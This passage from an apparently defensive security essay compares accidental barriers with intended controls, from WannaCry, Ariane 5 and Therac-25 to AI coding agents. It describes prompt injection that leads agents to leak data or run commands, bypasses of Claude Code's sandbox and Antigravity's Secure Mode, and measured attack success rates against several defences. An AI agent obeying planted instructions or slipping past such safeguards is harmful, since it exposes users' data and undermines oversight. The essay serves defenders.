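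### WannaCry's domain check

The WannaCry worm contained the barrier that stopped it. On 12 May 2017 it spread quickly through British hospitals and computers elsewhere, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins describes what happened in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). He ran a sample and saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain to track how far the malware had spread, using the connections from infected computers, as he had done with several thousand other domains in the previous year.

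A colleague at another company then found that the sample no longer worked, but one of Hutchins's employees read the code and concluded that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins ran the malware on a test machine. It did nothing when the domain was reachable and encrypted the machine when the connection was blocked. WannaCry tried to contact the domain before doing anything else and stopped if the connection succeeded.

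Some people assumed that WannaCry's developers had built in an emergency switch. Hutchins thought it more likely that they had made a mistake while trying to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated environment that may answer requests for any domain, even an unregistered one. Malware can therefore be programmed to stop if it gets an answer from a domain that should be unregistered. Once Hutchins had registered the domain, every copy of WannaCry that could reach it stopped, as it would have in such a sandbox.

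TechCentral later reported data from the company Kryptos showing that the domain had stopped about 100 million attempted infections. By then the barrier was no longer accidental, because Hutchins had promised to keep the domain running to prevent further infections. His servers had come close to their maximum load on the first day.

Hutchins also warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Variants without it did appear later, and the registered domain had no effect on them. As with the syntax error in Amazon Q, the protection depended on a flaw in the attacker's code, which the defenders could exploit but could not stop the attacker from fixing.

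Kerckhoffs's principle (1883) holds that only a key should need to stay secret, which explains why both the attackers and the defenders were in a weak position. WannaCry's check failed the attackers as soon as an outsider saw the one fixed domain in the code. Necurs, another piece of malware, looked up five random domains instead, so a researcher who knew the method still would not know which ones to register. The defenders could rely on the barrier only against attackers who had not learned of it or could not change their code, and researchers announced it publicly on the day of the attack.

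The check also had a dangerous default. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless something explicitly permits it. They reasoned that a mistake in such a system usually blocks a legitimate request, which people notice quickly. If a system instead permits everything except a list of exclusions, a mistake can let an intruder in unnoticed.

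WannaCry tried to contact a web domain and encrypted files unless it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins registered the domain, and his servers answered. This didn't protect computers with no route to the internet, and an administrator who blocked the domain because it looked malicious would have removed the protection from a whole network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped ensure that nobody mistook Hutchins's servers for the criminals' own.

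### Ariane 5 and a number that grew too large

A barrier can also disappear when its surroundings change, even without an attack. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 37 seconds into its flight sequence and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the fault to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

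The software converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in flight, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down. Its backup had already shut down for the same reason, at most 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

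On Ariane 4, the flight path had kept the number small enough. This barrier was accidental because nobody had chosen the path to protect the software, but engineers had considered the risk. They had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed physical limits or a large margin made an error impossible. The source code did not record this justification, and the Board found that the assumption was therefore "essentially obscured, though not deliberately," from outside reviewers.

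The calculation that failed was no longer useful by then. It helped to align the unit before launch, and it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because Ariane 4 engineers had wanted to be able to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, an option they used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature. The Board presumed that engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

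Tests could have revealed the problem. The organisations involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. The original plan for testing the whole flight control system included the real units, but in 1992 the project decided to simulate them instead. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board warned that it was risky to assume earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. It also recommended that suppliers of critical devices declare the devices' operating limits.

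The designers meant the shutdown to be a safe response because they expected random hardware faults, which would leave a healthy backup to take over. But both units ran the same software on the same kind of data, so they failed together. Denying access by default is sensible for a program that guards files, but a rocket in flight has no equivalent way to stop safely.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

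The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation and separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. These were intended controls, so the case differs from the others. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all of the older hardware protections. It also reused software routines from the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, although the company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the ones from the Therac-20.

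After the accidents, investigators found that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that had contributed to two deaths in Tyler, Texas. The older machine's interlocks had prevented injuries and so hidden the error. The machine's safety record reflected the software and interlocks together, but could easily be mistaken for evidence about the software alone. A low attack success rate is similarly ambiguous, because it may come from a model's resistance or from a fault later in the chain.

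AECL's 1983 risk analysis did not correct the mistake. The company left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

AECL also remained confident after early reports of harm. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. The first Tyler overdose followed in March. AECL again said that the machine could not have caused an overdose and suggested that the hospital had an electrical problem, but nobody could find one. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and a second patient received an overdose four days later.

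AECL recalled the machines in 1987. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes the final review, which called for ten hardware changes, most importantly interlocks. Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a property of the whole system rather than the software, so a program that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. They also advise engineers to record the reason for each design decision so that nobody later undoes it by accident.

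That advice applies to intended controls too. AECL's engineers knew that the interlocks protected patients, but didn't know that the interlocks were compensating for a particular error in software the company would reuse. Thirty years later, Leveson reports in *The Therac-25* that software now often controls the remaining hardware backups, so a backup may not be independent of the fault it is supposed to catch.

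### When people know about the weakness

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found damage to booster rocket seals after several shuttle flights. Each shuttle had returned safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It differs from Hyrum's law, which mostly describes people who do not realise what they depend on, because the engineers had seen the warning signs.

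Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Its central argument, quoted in Willison (2025), is that companies let a language model's output trigger actions with real consequences even though they know the model may not follow its instructions consistently, especially when an attacker can influence what it reads. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax their guard or remove human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". Rehberger concludes that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security.

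Normalisation of deviance fits some of the older cases better than others. Chrome's engineers knew that sendBeacon skipped the preflight and left it that way for two years, expecting a fix. This is close to what Vaughan described, although they eventually acted without a disaster to prompt them. AECL received reports of injured patients and explained them away, which looks more like denial than gradual acceptance. Nobody working on Ariane 5 had seen the number overflow on an earlier flight, and most of the website owners who relied on magic quotes did not know it was there, so neither group had a known problem to start accepting as normal.

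Rehberger's argument therefore applies most directly where developers can see attacks partly succeed. A web agent that starts to follow an attacker's instructions and then loses track of the goal resembles a shuttle that returns with damaged seals. The outcome is good, but the agent has already done something its developers did not want. Developers who see such partial failures and accept them because no data has leaked are doing what Vaughan described.

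The argument explains how an organisation can become less cautious after a run of good luck, but it is weaker as a prediction because it doesn't show whether the luck will end soon. Some practices that look risky at first turn out to be acceptable, and a run of successes is some evidence of that as long as conditions stay the same.

### Address translation, a barrier that lasted

Network address translation (NAT) has protected ordinary users by accident for decades. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, does not have enough addresses for every device, so a home router gives each device a private address and lets them all share one public address. When a laptop contacts a website, the router records the connection in a table so it can return the reply to the laptop. If a stranger sends a packet that matches nothing in the table, the router has no device to forward it to and drops it.

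Engineers introduced network address translation (NAT) to save addresses. In *Local Network Protection for IPv6* (RFC 4864), Van de Velde, Hain and colleagues (2007) write that NAT "was not developed as a security mechanism" and describe its filtering as a side effect. The router blocks unsolicited incoming traffic because its translation table has no matching entry. Translating addresses provides no security by itself. If an administrator configures the router to pass all incoming traffic to one computer, that computer is as exposed as it would be without NAT.

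Network address translation (NAT) does protect against many simple attacks. WannaCry, for example, tried to connect to random addresses on the internet, and a home router with default settings would not have passed such a connection to the computers behind it. The router could not have stopped the worm from spreading between two computers on the same home network. NAT also doesn't help when a user downloads malicious software, because the connection then starts from inside the network.

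NAT happens to follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, since it admits an incoming packet only if the packet matches an entry in its translation table. An attacker's ingenuity helps less against NAT than against a model that resists familiar wording, because writing a better packet does not add an entry to the table.

The newer addressing system, IPv6, has enough addresses for every device, which makes NAT unnecessary. Removing NAT without a replacement would leave many home computers open to connections from strangers. Van de Velde and colleagues therefore went through the benefits that people attributed to NAT and named another way to provide each one. To replace the filtering that NAT had provided by accident, they recommended that home routers include a firewall that by default admits only replies to traffic from inside. They also wanted users to have an easy way to allow exceptions,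 such as for online games, and an explanation of the risks.

They also found that the size of the IPv6 address space protects against worms. Even at 40 gigabits per second, an attacker would need over 5,000 years to try every address in a typical subnet, so a worm could not find victims by scanning. This protection too depends on how people use the system. It disappears if an administrator numbers devices in a predictable pattern, because the attacker can then skip most of the addresses.

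NAT probably lasted because people needed it for something other than security. As long as addresses were scarce, an internet provider could not remove it from home connections without finding another way to connect several devices. Its filtering also followed directly from how it translated addresses, so an ordinary software update was unlikely to remove the filtering and keep the translation. However, users who wanted to run a web server or play certain games configured their routers to admit traffic that NAT would have blocked.

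### How far the comparison with agents goes

The older cases suggest that a barrier's survival depends more on who has a reason to keep it than on whether anyone intended it. The cases also differ in how easily people could notice that a barrier was gone.

| Barrier | Who had a reason to keep it | What showed that it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Magic quotes | Owners of careless programs, who mostly did not know about it | Nothing, because programs ran as before |
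| The browser's check on JSON | Browser makers, who maintained it as a security rule | A bug report, although websites worked as before |
| WannaCry's domain check | Defenders, who could not control the worm's code | New variants that ignored the domain |
| Ariane 4's flight path | Nobody on the Ariane 5 project, which needed a different path | The loss of the rocket |
| Therac-20's interlocks | AECL, until it gave their work to software | Injured patients |
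| Address translation | Anyone with more devices than addresses | Direct connections from outside, unless a firewall blocked them |

By this measure, many barriers in agents are unlikely to last. Developers want models to write valid tool calls, read pages correctly and finish long tasks, so they are trying to remove the faults that stopped many attacks in earlier experiments. A test machine without a network connection is closer to NAT, as long as nobody needs to connect it. A plain-text interface falls between the two because it may suit its users for years before somebody asks for images.

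The cases cannot show how often accidental barriers fail. Five of the six are well known because a barrier failed or came close to failing, and barriers that hold do not get inquiry reports. If each year's changes remove a barrier with probability q, independently of earlier years, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − q)ⁿ. Over 20 years this is about 36 per cent if q is 0.05 and about 90 per cent if q is 0.005. Someone searching for famous failures would find several in either case, so the list cannot be used to choose between the two values. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need to list unplanned protections at one date, including those that later held, and record what happened to each.

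The two safety cases are also imperfect guides to security because neither the rocket nor the radiation machine faced an attacker. Their hidden errors caused harm only when ordinary use happened to trigger them. An attacker searches for such errors and can try a target again after each update. Losing an accidental barrier in an agent may therefore lead to harm sooner than losing the interlocks did.

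Agents are also less predictable than most of the older systems. A router with the same table handles the same packet the same way every time, but a model's behavior can vary between runs, so a single run may not show whether a barrier has gone.

Agents can also change faster than PHP did. PHP's developers accepted a plan to phase out magic quotes in 2008 and removed them about four years later, after a public discussion in which several people explained who would be at risk. A company that runs an agent may receive a new model several times a year, sometimes without being told.

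## How to tell an accidental barrier from an intended control

PHP's developers could publicly debate removing magic quotes because the feature had a name, a manual page and maintainers. Accidental barriers in agents usually have none of these. To judge whether a barrier is likely to last, a developer can first check what the vendor has promised in writing, then look at how the barrier works.

### What vendors promise to repair

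Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for a reported Windows flaw if the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it will by default only consider the flaw for a later version.

This commitment covers boundaries and some security features, such as BitLocker, which should keep encrypted data unreadable while a device is off. It does not cover what Microsoft calls defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but have known limits. Microsoft reasons that bypassing one poses no direct risk unless the attacker also has another way in.

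Microsoft can also exclude a feature from its repair commitment because of what the feature depends on. Shielded Virtual Machines, which help protect data from malicious administrators, rely on two protections that Microsoft does not repair by default, so it does not repair Shielded Virtual Machines by default either. The same reasoning applies to agents. For example, Copilot's link filter was no more dependable than the model's tendency to write links in the usual form.

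Those criteria apply to Windows. For AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its effect. The rating is critical if an attacker can take another user's data or use that user's privileges without the user doing anything, and important if the user has to click something. An obstacle that forces a click therefore lowers the rating, even if no one added it for security.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) started a reward programme for safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers planted text that makes an agent take a harmful action or leak the user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's reviewers from chasing one-off results, but it can also exclude a serious attack that an unreliable barrier stops most of the time. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries five times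 has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

According to its reward policy of May 2026, Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways to bypass the prompt that asks users before Claude Code runs a command. But if a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software on the machine then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not consider it a vulnerability.

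Vendors sometimes reject a report by pointing to another control. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor believed that a feature called Workspace Trust should mitigate the attack, so it did not regard the attack as a security issue. Customers can at least learn from such an answer which control they are relying on.

Reward rules are an imperfect guide to what a vendor will repair. SecurityWeek reports that Google's rewards cover attacks on its AI products that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. But Willison (2025) notes that Antigravity's known data leaks were ineligible for a reward, even though Google was fixing them. None of these companies promises to preserve a barrier that exists only because a model lacks skill or an interface lacks features.

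### Five questions about a barrier

Where the vendor has promised nothing, a developer can ask:

- Has anyone named the threat, and is anyone responsible for the barrier?
- Does a test fail if a developer removes the barrier?
- Does the barrier hold if the developer replaces the model?
- Does it refuse by default?
- Would anyone hear about it if it disappeared?

The questions about ownership, tests and notice help show whether the barrier is an intended control. The other two concern only its strength.

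Documentation often shows who is responsible for a barrier. Anthropic's security page for Claude Code says that in Manual mode the agent can write only inside the folder where it started, unless the user permits more. It also says that users must review proposed commands, and that organisations running cloud sessions on their own infrastructure must provide the isolation and network limits. A barrier can therefore have a documented purpose but an owner who does not know they are responsible for it.

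The owner of an intended control should have a test that attempts the forbidden action and fails if the action succeeds. Removing an accidental barrier usually causes no test to fail, and it may even improve scores on ordinary tasks because the agent can do more of what its users want.

Whether a barrier survives a new model depends largely on what enforces it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's permission rules as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", but calls the instruction files that users write for Claude "context, not enforced configuration". A written instruction to leave a folder alone may work well with one model and badly with the next.

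Changing the model can greatly change an agent's resistance to attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, ran the same attacks on an agent without added defences. The attack success rate was 13.3 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.5 per cent with Qwen-Max and 0.8 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A team that had tested its software only with DeepSeek could easily have attributed the model's resistance to the software.

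The question about defaults applies the principle of fail-safe defaults. The answer can depend on settings, so a developer has to consider the configuration in use. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before running any command that matches no rule. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. When Claude Code runs non-interactively, it doesn't ask the user to confirm that a new codebase is trustworthy.

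Microsoft gives notice of changes to its Windows criteria in a dated public list, so readers can see when it declared that a component was not a boundary. Vendors do not announce every change this way. *TrustFall* (Sergey, 2026) reports that a later version of Claude Code dropped a warning from the dialog where users say they trust a folder.

An owner can also fix a control that fails. CyberScoop describes a way to bypass Antigravity's Secure Mode. Google patched the flaw less than two months after it was reported and paid a reward for the report.

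### Seven barriers compared

The table applies the questions to seven barriers. Companies rarely publish their internal tests, so some of the answers are estimates.

| Barrier | Named threat and owner | Test fails if removed | Holds with a new model | Refuses by default | Notice if it disappears | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error in the Amazon Q intruder's code | No | No | Yes, the call never reaches the model | No, it breaks one call | No | Accidental |
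| Plain-text interface | Only if its maker chose it for security | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, it fetches nothing | Perhaps, as news of a feature | Usually accidental |
| Gemini's image sanitiser | Yes, Google | Likely | Yes, if it recognises every form of image | For outside images, not for links | Likely | Intended |
| Cost cap | Overspending, not attacks | Only a billing test | No, a cheaper model gets further | No, it allows everything until the money runs out | Perhaps to whoever holds the budget | Intended for cost, accidental for security |
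| Model unable to call tools | No | No, other scores improve | No | No, nothing checks the request | No, users hear of a better model | Accidental |
| Role labels | Yes, model developers | Likely, in safety tests | Only if the new model has learned them | No | Unlikely | Intended but weak |
| Sandbox without network access | Yes, if someone set it up for security | Likely, and easy to write | Yes | Yes | Likely, if it has an owner | Intended, or accidental if nobody chose it |

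A barrier can survive a change of model and still be accidental. The syntax error would have stopped the call whatever model Amazon used, but only the intruder could have maintained it. Role labels are an intended control, even though they protect users only if each new model learns to respect them.

Even a strong barrier may cover less than it seems to. According to a University of Vermont guide, the operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox regardless of what a command does. The sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to the agent's built-in tool for reading files. So when a tester sees a shell command fail to open a file, the agent may still be able to read it with that tool.

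### Limits set for cost

A cost cap is hard to classify because somebody set it deliberately and it stops some attacks. In INFUSE, for example, a cost cap probably ended some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs before an attack could finish. Limits on the number of steps can have the same effect. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes such a limit in its general model of an agent, which stops when it considers the task complete or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

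Suppose a run has a budget B and each step costs c. The agent can take at most B/c steps, so an attack that needs m steps can finish only if m ≤ B/c. With a budget of $1.50 and steps that cost 15 cents each, the agent stops after 10 steps. If the provider halves its price, the agent can take 20 steps, so an attack that needs 14 can now finish.

A spending limit can also be an intended control against a different threat. Willison advises letting a coding agent see only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can do only limited damage. The limit caps the loss directly, so a fall in prices does not raise the maximum loss.

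It therefore makes sense to classify a barrier separately for each threat. If a limit on an agent's runs is meant to improve security as well as control costs, the team would have to define it by the harm it allows, such as the number of messages the agent may send to outsiders, and keep it when prices fall.

### How AWS added a control

In October 2025 AWS published a bulletin about prompt injection in Amazon Q Developer and Kiro, another of its coding tools. Q could run certain commands without asking the user. Some search files or print text, and two are network commands that might leak data through DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses.

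Until AWS changed this, users' safety depended partly on circumstances that nobody maintained as protection. According to AWS, an attack through the search and print commands required an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file. A developer could meet both conditions in ordinary work, for example by asking the agent about a project downloaded from a stranger.

AWS then added the confirmation prompt to the search and print commands on 17 July 2025 and to the network commands on 29 July. The prompt counts as an intended control on most of the five questions. AWS named the commands and versions and gave an address for security concerns. The prompt appears whichever model proposed the command, and a test only has to check that Q waits for an answer.

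The default is less clear. AWS fixed the network commands 12 days after the others, which suggests it was correcting a list of exceptions one group at a time. If so, a harmful command nobody had thought of could still run without a prompt.

AWS also published the bulletin late, 82 days after the first update. In Kiro, the new prompts appear only in Supervised mode. The bulletin lists Kiro 0.1.42 as both affected and fixed, which could confuse anyone checking whether they need to upgrade.

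Frequent permission prompts can also wear users down. Slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access, which the operating system should enforce, from when it must ask the user for permission, which causes the fatigue.

A team could turn a plain-text interface into a control in much the same way. It would write a rule that the interface must not contact outside addresses found in a model's answer, and make someone responsible for that rule. It would also add a test that displays an answer containing an outside image and checks that no request leaves the machine. If a colleague later added support for images, the test would fail, and they would learn that the interface first needed something like Gemini's sanitiser.

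### What enforcement costs

Strict enforcement can make an agent much less useful. In the *CapLite* defence (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), the model proposes actions but ordinary code decides whether they may run. The model first sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists the actions that will change something, such as sending an email. No later step can add to that list. The agent then reads emails, files or web pages to fill in missing details, and the code checks each action before it runs.

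The check covers an action's sensitive arguments, which are those that decide whom or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount. Let G(q) be the set of values stated in the user's request q. An action with sensitive arguments a₁, …, aₖ can run only if it is on the original list and each aᵢ is either in G(q) or confirmed by the user.

If a user asks the agent to send a summary to a particular address, planted text cannot redirect the email, because the attacker's address is not in the request. But if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill, CapLite has to ask for confirmation. Nobody was available to confirm in the experiment, so such tasks counted as failures.

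Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on AgentDojo with 15 open models of 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. They compared it with four defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules or the program that the software then enforces.

| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 50.2% | 59.4% |
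| Progent | A policy on tool calls | 676 | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 435 | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | A plan and a list of constraints | 214 | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 27.2% | 24.9% |
| CapLite | A plan that code must approve | 0 | 29.0% | 28.1% |

Under attack, agents completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks with CapLite than with no defence. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to small models' poor planning. In 43 per cent of CapLite's failures without an attack, the plan left out an action the task needed, while requests for confirmation accounted for only 8 to 12 per cent. The design also contributes, because its plans cannot repeat a step for each item found or choose a different step after reading something. More capable models also completed fewer tasks with CapLite. Under attack, Qwen3.5-9B completed 84.4 per cent of tasks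 with no defence and 33.2 per cent with CapLite.

Some of CapLite's perfect score could also reflect inactivity, since agents changed something in only 24.4 per cent of the attacked runs. But in tests on eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the researchers removed the final check, and 53 succeeded when they let the model add actions after reading outside material. The final check and the restriction on adding actions were therefore both stopping attacks. Letting the model write values itself, instead of choosing from a list, allowed no attacks as long as the final check remained.

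The guarantee does not cover message text, dates or the agent's final answer, and the 13,935 runs exclude attacks whose only goal was to insert a sentence into that answer.

The other defences show why the question about replacing the model matters even when software enforces the rules. None of 929 attacks succeeded when Gemma-4-E2B wrote Progent's policies, but 118 did when the larger Gemma-4-12B wrote them. The larger model was much easier to hijack, and its policies did not make up for that.

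People can write the policies instead. In tests with GPT-4o, Ji and colleagues found that no attack succeeded against Progent with a handwritten policy, while 4.6 per cent succeeded when a model wrote it. They also found that enforcing a policy reduced ordinary performance only slightly, while redesigning the whole agent reduced it most. But the handwritten policy relied on substantial prior knowledge, so writing an equally good one for a new product could take a lot of work.

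### When defences break the agent

Adding more defences can create new accidental barriers. Chen and colleagues tested 13 defences alone and in stacks of up to four, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One stack of four stopped all 240 attacks, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 32 without defences. A simpler pair, which marked outside text and restricted the available tools, let through 0.4 per cent of attacks, and the agent completed 31 tasks.

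The researchers attributed 30 of the larger stack's 38 failed tasks to interactions between defences. The most common visible symptom was a malformed tool call. Defences can also damage the data a tool needs. In one task, a defence that marks untrusted text added characters to a file's identifier, so the tool reported that the file did not exist.

Each defence in the stack was an intended control, but much of their combined protection came from leaving the agent unable to do its job. When Chen and colleagues preserved information about where cleaned text had come from, the agent completed 35 per cent of ordinary tasks instead of 5 per cent, and still no attack succeeded. The agent therefore did not need to malfunction to resist those attacks.

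However, that test used a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers tailored attacks to each stack, 8 of 100 succeeded against the four defences and 8 of 100 against the pair. The four defences therefore did not make the agent immune. The equal counts do not establish that the two stacks are equally strong, because the attacks differed between them and each true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent.

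### The case for keeping accidental barriers

Leaving accidental barriers in place can be reasonable. They need no development work, and some stop real attacks, as expired credentials did for some victims of the Nx malware. Removing one before an intended control is ready would expose users for no benefit. Microsoft also keeps many defence-in-depth features that it does not promise to fix, so a protection can be worth having without a guarantee.

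An accidental barrier might stop many attacks if most attackers are unsophisticated. Ji and colleagues argue that attackers usually have little computing power and know little about the system they are attacking, which makes fixed templates the most practical method. But the attackers in the Nx case revised their instructions within hours.

Some accidental barriers also cause users more trouble than they appear to. A model that garbles tool calls hinders its users as well as attackers, and developers would be wrong to preserve that fault for security. A plain-text interface, by contrast, may cause its users no trouble for years.

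Developers can keep a harmless accidental barrier without counting on it. When they use the earlier formula to estimate an attack's chance of success, they can set that barrier's factor to 1, as though the barrier were absent. Suppose a model follows planted instructions in 40 per cent of trials and writes a usable tool call in 10 per cent of those, and a gate wrongly allows 5 per cent of harmful calls. The measured attack success rate is 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.2 per cent. Changing the accidental barrier's factor from 0.10 to 1 raises the estimate to 0.40 × 0.05, or 2 per cent.

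The developers should plan for the higher figure. If 2 per cent is too high for an agent that handles payments, they need a better gate now, while the garbled calls still stop most of the attacks.
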